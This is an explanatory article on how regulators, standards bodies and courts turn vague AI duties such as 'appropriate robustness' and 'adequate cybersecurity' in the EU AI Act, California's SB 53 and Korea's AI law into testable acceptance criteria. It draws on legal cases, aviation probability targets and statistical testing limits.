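# How regulators and standards bodies decide whether a new AI system meets a vague performance obligation

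## What a vague performance obligation is and who decides whether it is met

A performance obligation is a legal duty to achieve a stated result by whatever method the responsible party chooses. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) contrasts it with a rule that prescribes the method. The report summarises a May 2002 workshop that brought together officials from a dozen American government agencies with economists, engineers, lawyers and political scientists. In the journal version, Coglianese and Nash (2003) point out that the Code of Hammurabi required the builder of a house to "make the walls solid" but let him decide how.

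A performance obligation is vague when its key word ("solid", "appropriate", "adequate", "reasonable") has no defined measure. Recent AI laws contain many such words. A developer can spend heavily on safety and still not know whether it has complied with such a law until an official, an assessor or a judge decides.

### Three ways to write a duty

One example, a car on an unlit road, comes from the 1988 American judgment *Wood v. General Motors*. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, discusses the case.

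A legislature can prescribe a method, such as requiring every car to have headlights, which an inspector can check by looking at the car. Or it can require a result, such as the driver being able to see in the dark. The court remarked that these two rules hardly differ in practice. Montgomery and colleagues reply that this shows some lack of imagination, because infrared equipment might one day do the same job more cheaply than headlights. A manufacturer could then drop the headlights under the second rule but not under the first.

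The third way, which lawyers call management-based regulation, is to require the manufacturer to study the hazards of night driving, write a plan to reduce them, follow the plan and keep records. The rule doesn't set how well the driver must be able to see, so a manufacturer could follow every step and still legally sell a car with poor visibility. An inspector can check the paperwork without deciding how much visibility is enough.

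Coglianese and colleagues treat the first two ways as ends of one spectrum, based on how much discretion the regulated company keeps. Montgomery and colleagues put management-based rules outside this spectrum. Performance obligations themselves cover a wide range of it. In the workshop's example, a loose rule forbids a railway to let the vegetation beside its track become "a fire hazard", while a tight rule requires the vegetation to stay at least three feet from the track. Both rules state results, but only the tight one can be checked with a tape measure. The phrase "Be safe", which one of the Mercatus paper's authors often heard in the halls of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, is at the loosest end.

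A rule called a performance standard can still leave a company little choice about how to comply. A standard for a single pump may leave a factory almost no choice. A broad safety target for a nuclear plant may leave the operator little more if the regulator also dictates how to model accidents on a computer and has to approve the model.

Montgomery and colleagues use a scheme from Hemenway (1980) to show what a vague duty lacks. A complete performance standard has a requirement (the driver can see in the dark), a criterion (she can pick out a pedestrian at, say, 100 metres) and a test (who measures this, on what road, in what weather). A legislature that writes a vague performance obligation supplies the requirement and leaves the criterion and the test to others. The obligation therefore lacks an acceptance criterion, which is the number, comparison or checklist a decision-maker uses to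 conclude that the company has done enough.

### Why legislators leave the words loose, and what it costs

Companies usually know their own technology better than the legislature does, and they can look for the cheapest way to achieve a given result. If a rule prescribes a method and the hazard changes, everyone must keep using the outdated method until someone amends the rule. For these reasons, American presidents since a 1993 executive order have told federal agencies to prefer performance objectives to prescribed methods where feasible.

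An obligation may also be vague because the technology is new and nobody yet knows what to prescribe. Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires certain systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. Legislators set this requirement before there was an agreed way to measure it, and the article's second paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

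A vague performance obligation leaves both inspectors and companies less certain about what counts as compliance. Inspectors used to checklists dislike having to judge whether a company's performance is good enough, and some workshop participants thought it might take a generation for them to get used to it. Companies fear the discretion this gives inspectors. Small firms in particular may prefer to be told what to do, because finding an acceptable method costs money. Governments and trade associations sometimes help them with codes of practice, but these tend to bring back the prescriptions that the performance standard replaced.

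Measuring performance is a deeper problem. A regulator can measure a smokestack's emissions with a meter, but for a nuclear meltdown it has to rely on predictions from models that leave out scenarios and contain value judgments. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion," in which a company interprets its own data in good faith and concludes that its design will perform well, when a disinterested analyst would have found problems. The more complex the analysis, the fewer outsiders can catch this. The warning applies closely to advanced AI, because the AI harms that most worry legislators are rare or have not yet happened.

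Loose drafting explains only part of this uncertainty. Several participants observed that a prescriptive rule can hide uncertainty about safety, because a company can show that it fitted the required device even if nobody has established how much safety the device provides. A performance obligation at least makes that question explicit.

Little is known about how well performance obligations work compared with the alternatives. The workshop participants mostly leaned towards them but admitted that they had hardly any empirical studies to go on. Seventeen years later, Montgomery and colleagues strongly favoured them but still presented their main advantages as theoretical. The workshop suggested prescribing the design instead when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work. Advanced AI arguably meets the first condition but not the second.

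### Who can settle what

The legislature writes the obligation, decides whom it binds and sets the penalties. It cannot foresee every product and is slow to amend laws. It can delegate part of the work but does not always want to. An earlier draft of SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The state's Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can adopt them.

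A regulator applies the statute's wording. It can publish its interpretation, investigate, and fine a company or take it to court, but it cannot rewrite the statute, and a court may reject its interpretation. South Korea's AI law, which has applied since January 2026, involves several bodies. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafted guidelines and a decree specifying the details the law had left to decree, and promised at least a year without fines. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the guidelines are non-binding, the minister can confirm a system's status when it is in doubt, expert committees may advise, and courts ultimately resolve disputes.

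Standards bodies are committees of technical experts, largely from industry, that write down methods and numbers. They can supply the criterion and test that a vague obligation lacks, but only a statute or a regulator can give their standards legal force.

An assessor checks a product or a company against stated requirements, which works well when a requirement has a clear answer. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, sorts the checks under that article into two groups. Some are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. Others need judgment in context, such as whether the tests were thorough or the accuracy thresholds suit the system's use. Without an agreed standard, assessors must make those judgments themselves, and two competent assessors may well differ.

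Courts make the final decision on what the statute means, but only when somebody brings a dispute, often years after the product went on sale. They decide on the facts of that dispute. A judge can rule that a company's testing was inadequate but is badly placed to design an adequate testing programme.

Between them these actors have four routes from vague words to a decision:

- Guidance. The regulator publishes how it reads the duty. Formally this binds nobody, though a company that ignores it takes a risk. The Commission has issued guidelines of this kind on the AI Act's prohibitions and on its definition of an AI system, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview records.
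- A case-specific ruling. The regulator decides how the duty applies to one product or one company. The applicant gets a much firmer answer than guidance gives, and its competitors may or may not be able to rely on it.
- A standard. Experts agree on a method or a level, and the law treats those who follow it as compliant. The strongest European form is the harmonised standard, which a standards body writes at the Commission's request. It brings a presumption of conformity: authorities take it that the company has met the law unless someone shows otherwise.
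- Conformity assessment. Either the maker or an outside body checks the actual product or organisation. In the EU the outside body is a "notified body", which a member state designates.

The routes often combine. A notified body, for instance, will normally check a product against a harmonised standard where one exists.

### Before the sale and after it

The decision can also come before or after sale, depending on the law. If the law requires approval before sale, the maker must produce evidence that the product conforms, and the product stays off the market until somebody finds that it does. Weak evidence therefore counts against the maker. If the law is enforced after sale, the maker decides for itself that it complies and starts selling. The authority must then discover and prove any breach, so weak evidence favours the maker. The workshop participants described this as a question of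 who "owns" the uncertainty. They compared one answer, in which government waits until a danger is obvious, to the criminal law's "innocent until proven guilty".

The AI laws differ on whether a system must be assessed before release. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, reaches the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces this requirement to the EU's older product safety laws. In California, a developer must publish certain documents by the time it releases a model, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, and the Attorney General must bring a civil action to punish a violation.

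The AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models combine the two. No authority has to approve the model before release, but under *Article 55* a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The burden of showing compliance therefore falls on the company, even though the model is already on sale.

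### The wording of the main AI duties

Several of these duties apply only to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, but companies need to know in advance whether the law covers them, so legislators have used computing power as a proxy for capability. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports the same computing threshold for the Korean safety duty. The EU's threshold is lower. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, which explains the term as a risk of large-scale harm from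 the most advanced models at any given point in time.

These thresholds in AI law are easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. California's legislators acknowledged this in the preamble to SB 53, where they wrote that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

The table gives the core wording, with the vague words in italics. The Californian text comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy. The Korean text is an English rendering from Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*.

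| Law and start date | Whom it binds | Wording | Result or process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (December 2027 or August 2028, by type of system) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "an *appropriate level* of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Result |
| | | "*as resilient as possible* regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Result |
| AI Act, Article 55 (August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the *state of the art*" | Process |
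| | | "assess and *mitigate* possible systemic risks at Union level" | Process, plus a result at no stated level |
| | | "ensure an *adequate level* of cybersecurity protection" | Result |
| California, SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | Large frontier developers | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which covers how they review the "*adequacy* of mitigations" | Process |
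| | All frontier developers | No "*materially* false or misleading statement" on catastrophic risk, unless made in good faith and "*reasonable* under the circumstances" | Neither: a limit on what they may state |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act, Article 32 (January 2026) | Operators of AI above the computing threshold | "Identify, assess, and *mitigate* risks" over the life cycle, and report the outcome to the ministry | Process, plus a result at no stated level |

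Most of the duties that concern results are in the European law. SB 53 sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Each large developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capability in its framework, and the law then requires the developer to follow that framework. The preamble mentions "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risk, but no operative duty repeats it. The measures in the Korean article are steps in a process, although its heading in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) list of articles, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", suggests a required result.

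Process duties are also vague. A duty to "mitigate" a risk does not specify how far the risk must be reduced. A company that cuts the risk by a tenth has mitigated it in one sense, and a regulator that finds this insufficient needs an acceptance criterion, just as it would if the law required a result.

The italicised words also rest on two different ideas, which the workshop participants had already separated. A legislator can base the required level on how much risk is tolerable, or on what known technology can achieve. "Appropriate" and "adequate" refer mainly to tolerable risk, while "as possible" and "state of the art" refer mainly to what technology can achieve. A system can meet one standard without meeting the other. If the best defence known against inputs crafted to fool a system still fails one time in five, a system with that defence may be as resilient as possible but fall short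 of an appropriate level for, say, medical use. How courts and regulators read such words is a legal question with a long history outside AI.

Even a measurable result may be the wrong one to measure. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor proxies for the performance of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In their example, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found popular drinks and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. No single wrong output explains the losses, so a provider could have declared a respectable accuracy figure even though the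 system failed at its task.

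## Working out what the words require

A decision-maker applying a word like "adequate" starts with the text of the law. EU lawyers consider the word's ordinary meaning, then the surrounding text, then the provision's purpose. They also apply general principles, above all proportionality, which means that a duty should go no further than its aim requires.

The AI Act, for example, requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk. In ordinary speech "adequate" means enough for some purpose, so the word alone doesn't establish how strong the protection must be. The same article deals with large-scale risks across the Union, and its purpose is to keep those risks down. Both suggest protection against people who could do harm on that scale with a stolen model. Proportionality limits the requirement, so the developer of a model that adds little risk doesn't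 need to guard it as heavily.

Reading an obligation in light of its purpose is the most powerful of these methods and the easiest to stretch, since nearly any extra safeguard reduces risk a little. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with Article 55, still relies heavily on it. Signatories agree to read every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and they accept that the speed of AI development makes such readings especially important. A signatory will therefore struggle to exploit a gap in the wording. The code also limits what such readings can require, since scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and small companies may get simpler ways to comply.

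The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, has already narrowly read the exception for "marginal risk", which lets a developer count only the risk that its model adds to what other models already pose. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office met the code's signatories in July 2026 and took the position that developers may use marginal risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, subject to strict proof and procedural requirements. Under a looser reading, each developer could cite its rivals' risks to justify weaker safeguards, and safeguards could fall across the industry.

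### From a commitment to a checklist

Commitment 8 of the code covers who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret this commitment and what companies should do first.

The commitment has three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, these mean supervising the whole effort, managing each risk, helping and keeping watch, and checking that it all works. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and information. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture". The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest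 need for clarification.

It starts with a legal analysis that uses the three methods above, proportionality, and *effet utile*, the EU principle that a provision should have some practical effect. It then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses both to derive priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 only.

A hypothetical case shows how such reasoning can run. Suppose a company gives all four responsibilities to its head of research.

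- **Ordinary meaning.** "Assurance" normally involves checking somebody else's work, which one person holding every role can't do. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) also paraphrases the measure as covering "all levels of the organisation".
- **Surrounding text.** Measure 1.1 obliges the company to describe the allocation in its safety framework, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy. The allocation must therefore be definite enough for an outsider to check.
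- **Purpose.** The company is supposed to catch risks that its researchers miss or play down. If the head of research checks her own decisions, the measure has hardly any effect.
- **Proportionality.** A start-up with fifteen employees might combine roles that a large company must separate. But the code also ties scrutiny to the risk of the model, so a tiny company with a very dangerous model would have a weaker excuse.

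One checklist question is whether the person who assures a risk reports to the person who owns it. An assessor can answer this from an organisation chart, so it is a much better question than whether responsibilities are "clear".

The words of a commitment rarely settle who should report to whom, so the comparison with other industries matters a great deal. Copying the reporting lines of banks or airlines, for example, is a judgment about what works, and it could be wrong for an AI company. A completed checklist shows only that the roles exist. The people in them may still be ignored, and the "healthy risk culture" that would prevent this is much harder to put on a list.

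### How much is enough

The kind of thing a duty requires is usually easier to work out than how much of it is required. Three common phrases, "reasonably practicable", "unreasonable risk" and "state of the art", call for different ways of deciding the amount.

The classic British case on "reasonably practicable" is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed Mr Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued. According to the case summary *Reasonably Practicable*, the Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) notes that the court treated the phrase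 as narrower than "physically possible".

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith described a computation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse the safeguard only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

The judgment gives no formula, but a modern version might look like this:

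*The owner may refuse if cost > k × (yearly risk removed) × (years of use) × (value of the harm)*

Here *k* is the disproportion factor, which must be greater than one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stretch of roadway has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fatal collapse. Props would cut this to 1 in 5,000 and last twenty years. They reduce the yearly risk by 0.0008, so over twenty years they prevent 0.016 deaths on average. If the decision-maker values preventing one death at £2 million, the props are worth £32,000.

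The owner clearly must install props that cost £20,000, and can probably refuse props that cost £640,000, twenty times their benefit. At £40,000 the props would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the owner must still install them because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. Between £40,000 and £640,000 the answer depends on *k*, which the phrase "gross disproportion" doesn't specify. If *k* is three, the owner must spend up to £96,000, and if it is ten, up to £320,000.

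"Unreasonable risk" involves a similar weighing, but without the extra weight on safety. On the usual account of American negligence law, a company should take a precaution when the burden of doing so is smaller than the likelihood of the harm multiplied by its severity, which is the same formula with *k* equal to one. The owner could then refuse the £40,000 props, so two laws that look almost identical to a layperson would lead to opposite results for the same tunnel.

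With AI, the likelihood is harder to determine than the factor. Imagine a monitoring system that costs €2 million a year and guards against a kind of misuse that would do €10 billion of damage. If it lowers the yearly chance of that misuse by 1 in 1,000, it is worth €10 million a year and both tests require it. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000, it is worth €100,000 a year and the developer has a good case for refusing to install it. An analyst may be unable to say which reduction is closer to the truth.

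The burden of proof may then decide the outcome. In *Edwards* the owner had to show the disproportion, so a developer under the same rule would have to install the system unless it could defend the low figure. In a negligence case the claimant normally has to prove the breach, so the same ignorance would help the developer. The EU code leans towards caution, because its signatories accept that the precautionary principle matters most where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

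A "state of the art" obligation requires a comparison between techniques. The phrase could mean what most competent developers do, the best technique shown to work in practice, or the most advanced result in the research literature. Suppose four of five leading developers screen requests for weapons advice with a single filter. The fifth also runs a second model that reviews whole conversations, and this catches more. A university team has published a still better method but has tried it only on small models. A developer with one filter meets the obligation under the first meaning but not under the other two.

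The code doesn't explicitly settle which reading is correct, but its recitals support the middle one. They encourage developers to "advance the state of the art", which suggests that the state of the art can exceed common practice but doesn't include untried research methods. Under the recitals, "appropriate" measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. That exception is demanding and doesn't mention cost, so a developer who objects to the expense has to rely on proportionality.

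Under this middle reading, the duty becomes stricter whenever one developer improves its safeguards. That is good for safety, but it gives companies a reason not to publish their best methods, because doing so could raise the standard for everyone, including themselves.

### Robust in what respect, and against what

None of these tests can start until the decision-maker knows what to measure. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of "robustness", but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) show in *Lost in Vagueness* that this wording does little to settle what to measure.

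A common intuition is that a system is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. This leaves open which changes and outputs count, and how small the changes must be. A European technical report on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system, so a decision-maker has to specify what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system should withstand ("robustness to what").

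The measure that should stay stable depends on which errors matter. For a filter that selects videos for children, the important measure is precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless, because excluding a harmless cartoon matters much less than letting a violent film through. A shop that wants to detect shoplifters may care more about recall, the share of shoplifters that the system flags, and accept some false alarms. Raising one of these measures often lowers the other, so a provider could report stable performance on one while the other fell sharply.

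Some disturbances are deliberate, such as an image that an attacker has altered to mislead the system. Others occur naturally, such as fog, typing errors or a change in the population using the product. Protection against deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may matter little to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

Tamponi and colleagues identify three things that determine which disturbances are relevant: the use case, the data and the model. An assessor of a system that reads CT scans, for example, might conclude from the use case that missed disease is the error to worry about, and that the system will have to handle different scanners, radiation doses and patient sizes. The assessor would then check which of these variations the training data include. If every scan came from one hospital, a different scanner is an obvious test. The model matters because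 some designs cope worse than others with particular disturbances, and some training techniques that raise accuracy on clean data also make certain models easier to attack.

The assessor then measures performance under normal conditions, introduces the chosen disturbances and measures the drop. "Appropriate robustness" now means something like "the share of diseased scans detected must not fall too far when the scanner changes". An engineer can design a test for that, although "too far" still needs a number.

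This procedure works best for a system with a specific job. A general-purpose model may both write software and give medical information, so there is no single performance to hold stable. The decision-maker would first have to pick particular uses or harms, and assessors could reasonably choose differently.

### Starting with principles and adding rules

Although vague words take this much work to interpret, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* against starting with specific rules for frontier AI, at least for now. Their example of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. A rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. The trade-off is much like the one between performance obligations and prescribed methods. Schuett and colleagues add that rules can encourage box-ticking, and that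 principles suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would reduce the risk.

They recommend that policymakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's capacity. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time, though some requirements could be rules from the start.

The oversight is essential to the proposal. A vague principle that nobody checks would leave developers free to interpret it in their own favour. Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their advice, and accept that more rules might be preferable if these turn out to be wrong:

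- A: The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- B: Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- C: Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices.
- D: What pays for developers is not always what is good for society.
- E: Regulators know too little about the technology and see too little of what developers do.
- F: Judging whether a company's practices are adequate suits regulators better than writing detailed rules.
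- G: Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Events in 2026 challenge E the most. The Commission gained power over general-purpose models on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself, with technical help from a consortium of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory. The consortium will build tools for evaluating cyber risks and carry out assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety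 and cyber risk assessment*. This also weakens C slightly, since some of the new testing methods will come from outside the developers.

Access doesn't remove the difficulty, however. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that developers still partly set themselves. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Her article is an opinion piece, but its underlying worry is supported by *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from GovAI, the research centre where Schuett and several of his co-authors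 worked. The report finds that biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes it harder to tell whether a developer has assessed the risk adequately.

That finding is arguably the more serious problem for F. Schuett and colleagues expected the regulator to judge adequacy before it was ready to write detailed rules. But if every developer measures something different, the regulator may need some rules before it can judge adequacy. GovAI therefore recommends standardising the format for reporting how much a model helps with biological misuse, and naming a response for each capability threshold.

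The case for B remains good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes risk management for general-purpose AI as nascent and warns that not every method will suit every developer. This is a reason to be careful about writing specific safeguards into rules, but a much weaker reason to let each company choose its own reporting format, since a bad format is easy to change.

There is less evidence about the other assumptions. The AI Office also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not joined its informal compliance talks. This is weaker evidence against G than it first appears, because the duty to publish a summary is fairly specific and applies to many companies besides frontier developers. The episode is therefore little evidence of how the largest companies deal with vague wording.

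The evidence so far supports the general direction Schuett and colleagues proposed, with rules coming sooner for reporting and measurement than for safeguards.

### What a court can undo

A regulator's reading holds only as long as the courts accept it. A developer that follows the EU code has some protection, but under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the AI Act attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, and that the code is not one. A court could therefore find that a signatory had breached Article 55 despite following the code faithfully. It could also find that the AI Office had read more into the code than the Act requires.

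Judges may also reject a test that earlier judges devised. In the later British case of *Baker*, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test from *Edwards* "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", according to a talk reported in the safety magazine SHP. He objected that Parliament had written "reasonably practicable" and nothing about disproportion. If courts took that view and simply weighed cost against risk, the mine owner could refuse the £40,000 props, even though the statute had not changed.

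When a regulator tries to punish a company for breaching a vaguely worded obligation, the company can object that it had no fair warning of the regulator's interpretation. The objection is stronger if the regulator relied on the law's purpose rather than its wording, and weaker if the regulator had published its interpretation beforehand.

Orders to improve raise the same problem. If a regulator orders a company to make its security "adequate", a judge enforcing the order can't easily tell whether the company has obeyed. The regulator does better to name the measures, such as separate approval for anyone who copies the model's weights, although this means writing for one company the kind of specific rule that the legislature left out.

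## Turning the words into a pass mark

The assessor of the CT-scan system still has to decide how many extra missed cases are too many when the scanner changes. That limit is her acceptance criterion, and it can take three forms:

- A number caps how often something may go wrong. It works when people agree on what counts as a failure and can count or calculate failures. A regulator can use one for a device that detects diabetic eye disease, for example, because a trial reveals how many patients the device misses.
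- A comparison requires the new product to do at least as well as something society already accepts, such as a human driver. Nobody has to decide how much risk is tolerable in the abstract, but somebody has to measure both sides.
- A process criterion is a checklist of steps for the maker to take. Regulators tend to use it when they can't measure the result. It is only as good as the evidence that makers who take these steps produce safe products.

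### One in a billion

American aviation rules require any "catastrophic" failure condition in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure condition is normally one that destroys the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's current guidance on this rule, interprets "extremely improbable" to mean that nobody should expect the failure during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. It also gives a numerical threshold, an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

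The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s and afterwards, British regulators reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. Systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 different failure conditions that could be catastrophic. An equal share for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

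In the third step, the regulators assumed a round number of conditions because they had found it too laborious to add up every hazard on the aircraft. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, together they would cause one catastrophe per million hours, which is the entire severe-accident rate the regulators started from.

The starting rate is also uncertain. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine *Vertical*, begins with four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. It reaches the same 10⁻⁷ only by adding that a safety objective should improve on the past.

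The FAA now defends the number mainly on the grounds that aircraft makers have used it alongside other safeguards for decades, with acceptable safety. It also treats the number as only part of the evidence. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. And a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

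Engineers usually arrive at such tiny probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the limit. But if one pump failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fuel, the chance is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore expects specific studies of whether failures are independent.

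AI safeguards raise the same problem. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent. But filters trained on similar data will probably miss many of the same requests.

### How much testing a number takes

A company could instead run the whole system many times and count the failures. The "rule of three" gives the number of trials it would need.

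Suppose the system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

A system with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone can't establish that.

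| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | At one trial per second | At one trial per flight hour, with one aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 4 months |
| One in a million | 3 million | 5 weeks | 340 years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 340,000 years |

These figures assume no failures. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 4,700 trials.

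The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and phrases each one 100 ways, she has 3,000 trials, but a model that fails on one phrasing will often fail on the others. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials are only as informative as 30, and the bound is 10% instead of 0.1%.

The bound also becomes invalid when the system's use changes. Three thousand clean answers to health questions from English-speaking adults don't establish a failure rate for teenagers writing in Swahili, or for a later version that can also order medicines.

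Adversaries are even harder to deal with, because they search for the inputs that cause failures. A safeguard that fails on one harmful request in 10,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 random trials without a failure. An attacker who automates 50,000 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method. Many frontier model tests concern misuse by determined people, and the failure rate on random requests is the wrong measure of that risk.

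### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make approved vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This phrase is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the government's page *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

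Any comparison with humans depends on which humans the regulator chooses. The official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland consulted on three possible standards for self-driving cars: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) recounts this history and proposes the careful and competent driver as the minimum.

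The average driver would be an easier standard to meet, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that careful drivers have two crashes per million miles, and that impaired drivers have twenty and account for a tenth of all miles. The average would then be 3.8, so a self-driving car with three crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a careful one.

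The consultation cites research by the American company Waymo as evidence that current vehicles do better than an average driver. The research reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. But a draft principle would require vehicles to be compared with unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in similar places, so Waymo's American figures alone would be a weak basis for approving a car in Britain.

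The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. It expects deployments in Britain to be too small in the short to medium term for statistically significant conclusions. If careful drivers caused one death per 300 million miles, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rule of three means a company would need about 900 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late for a decision made before the car goes on sale.

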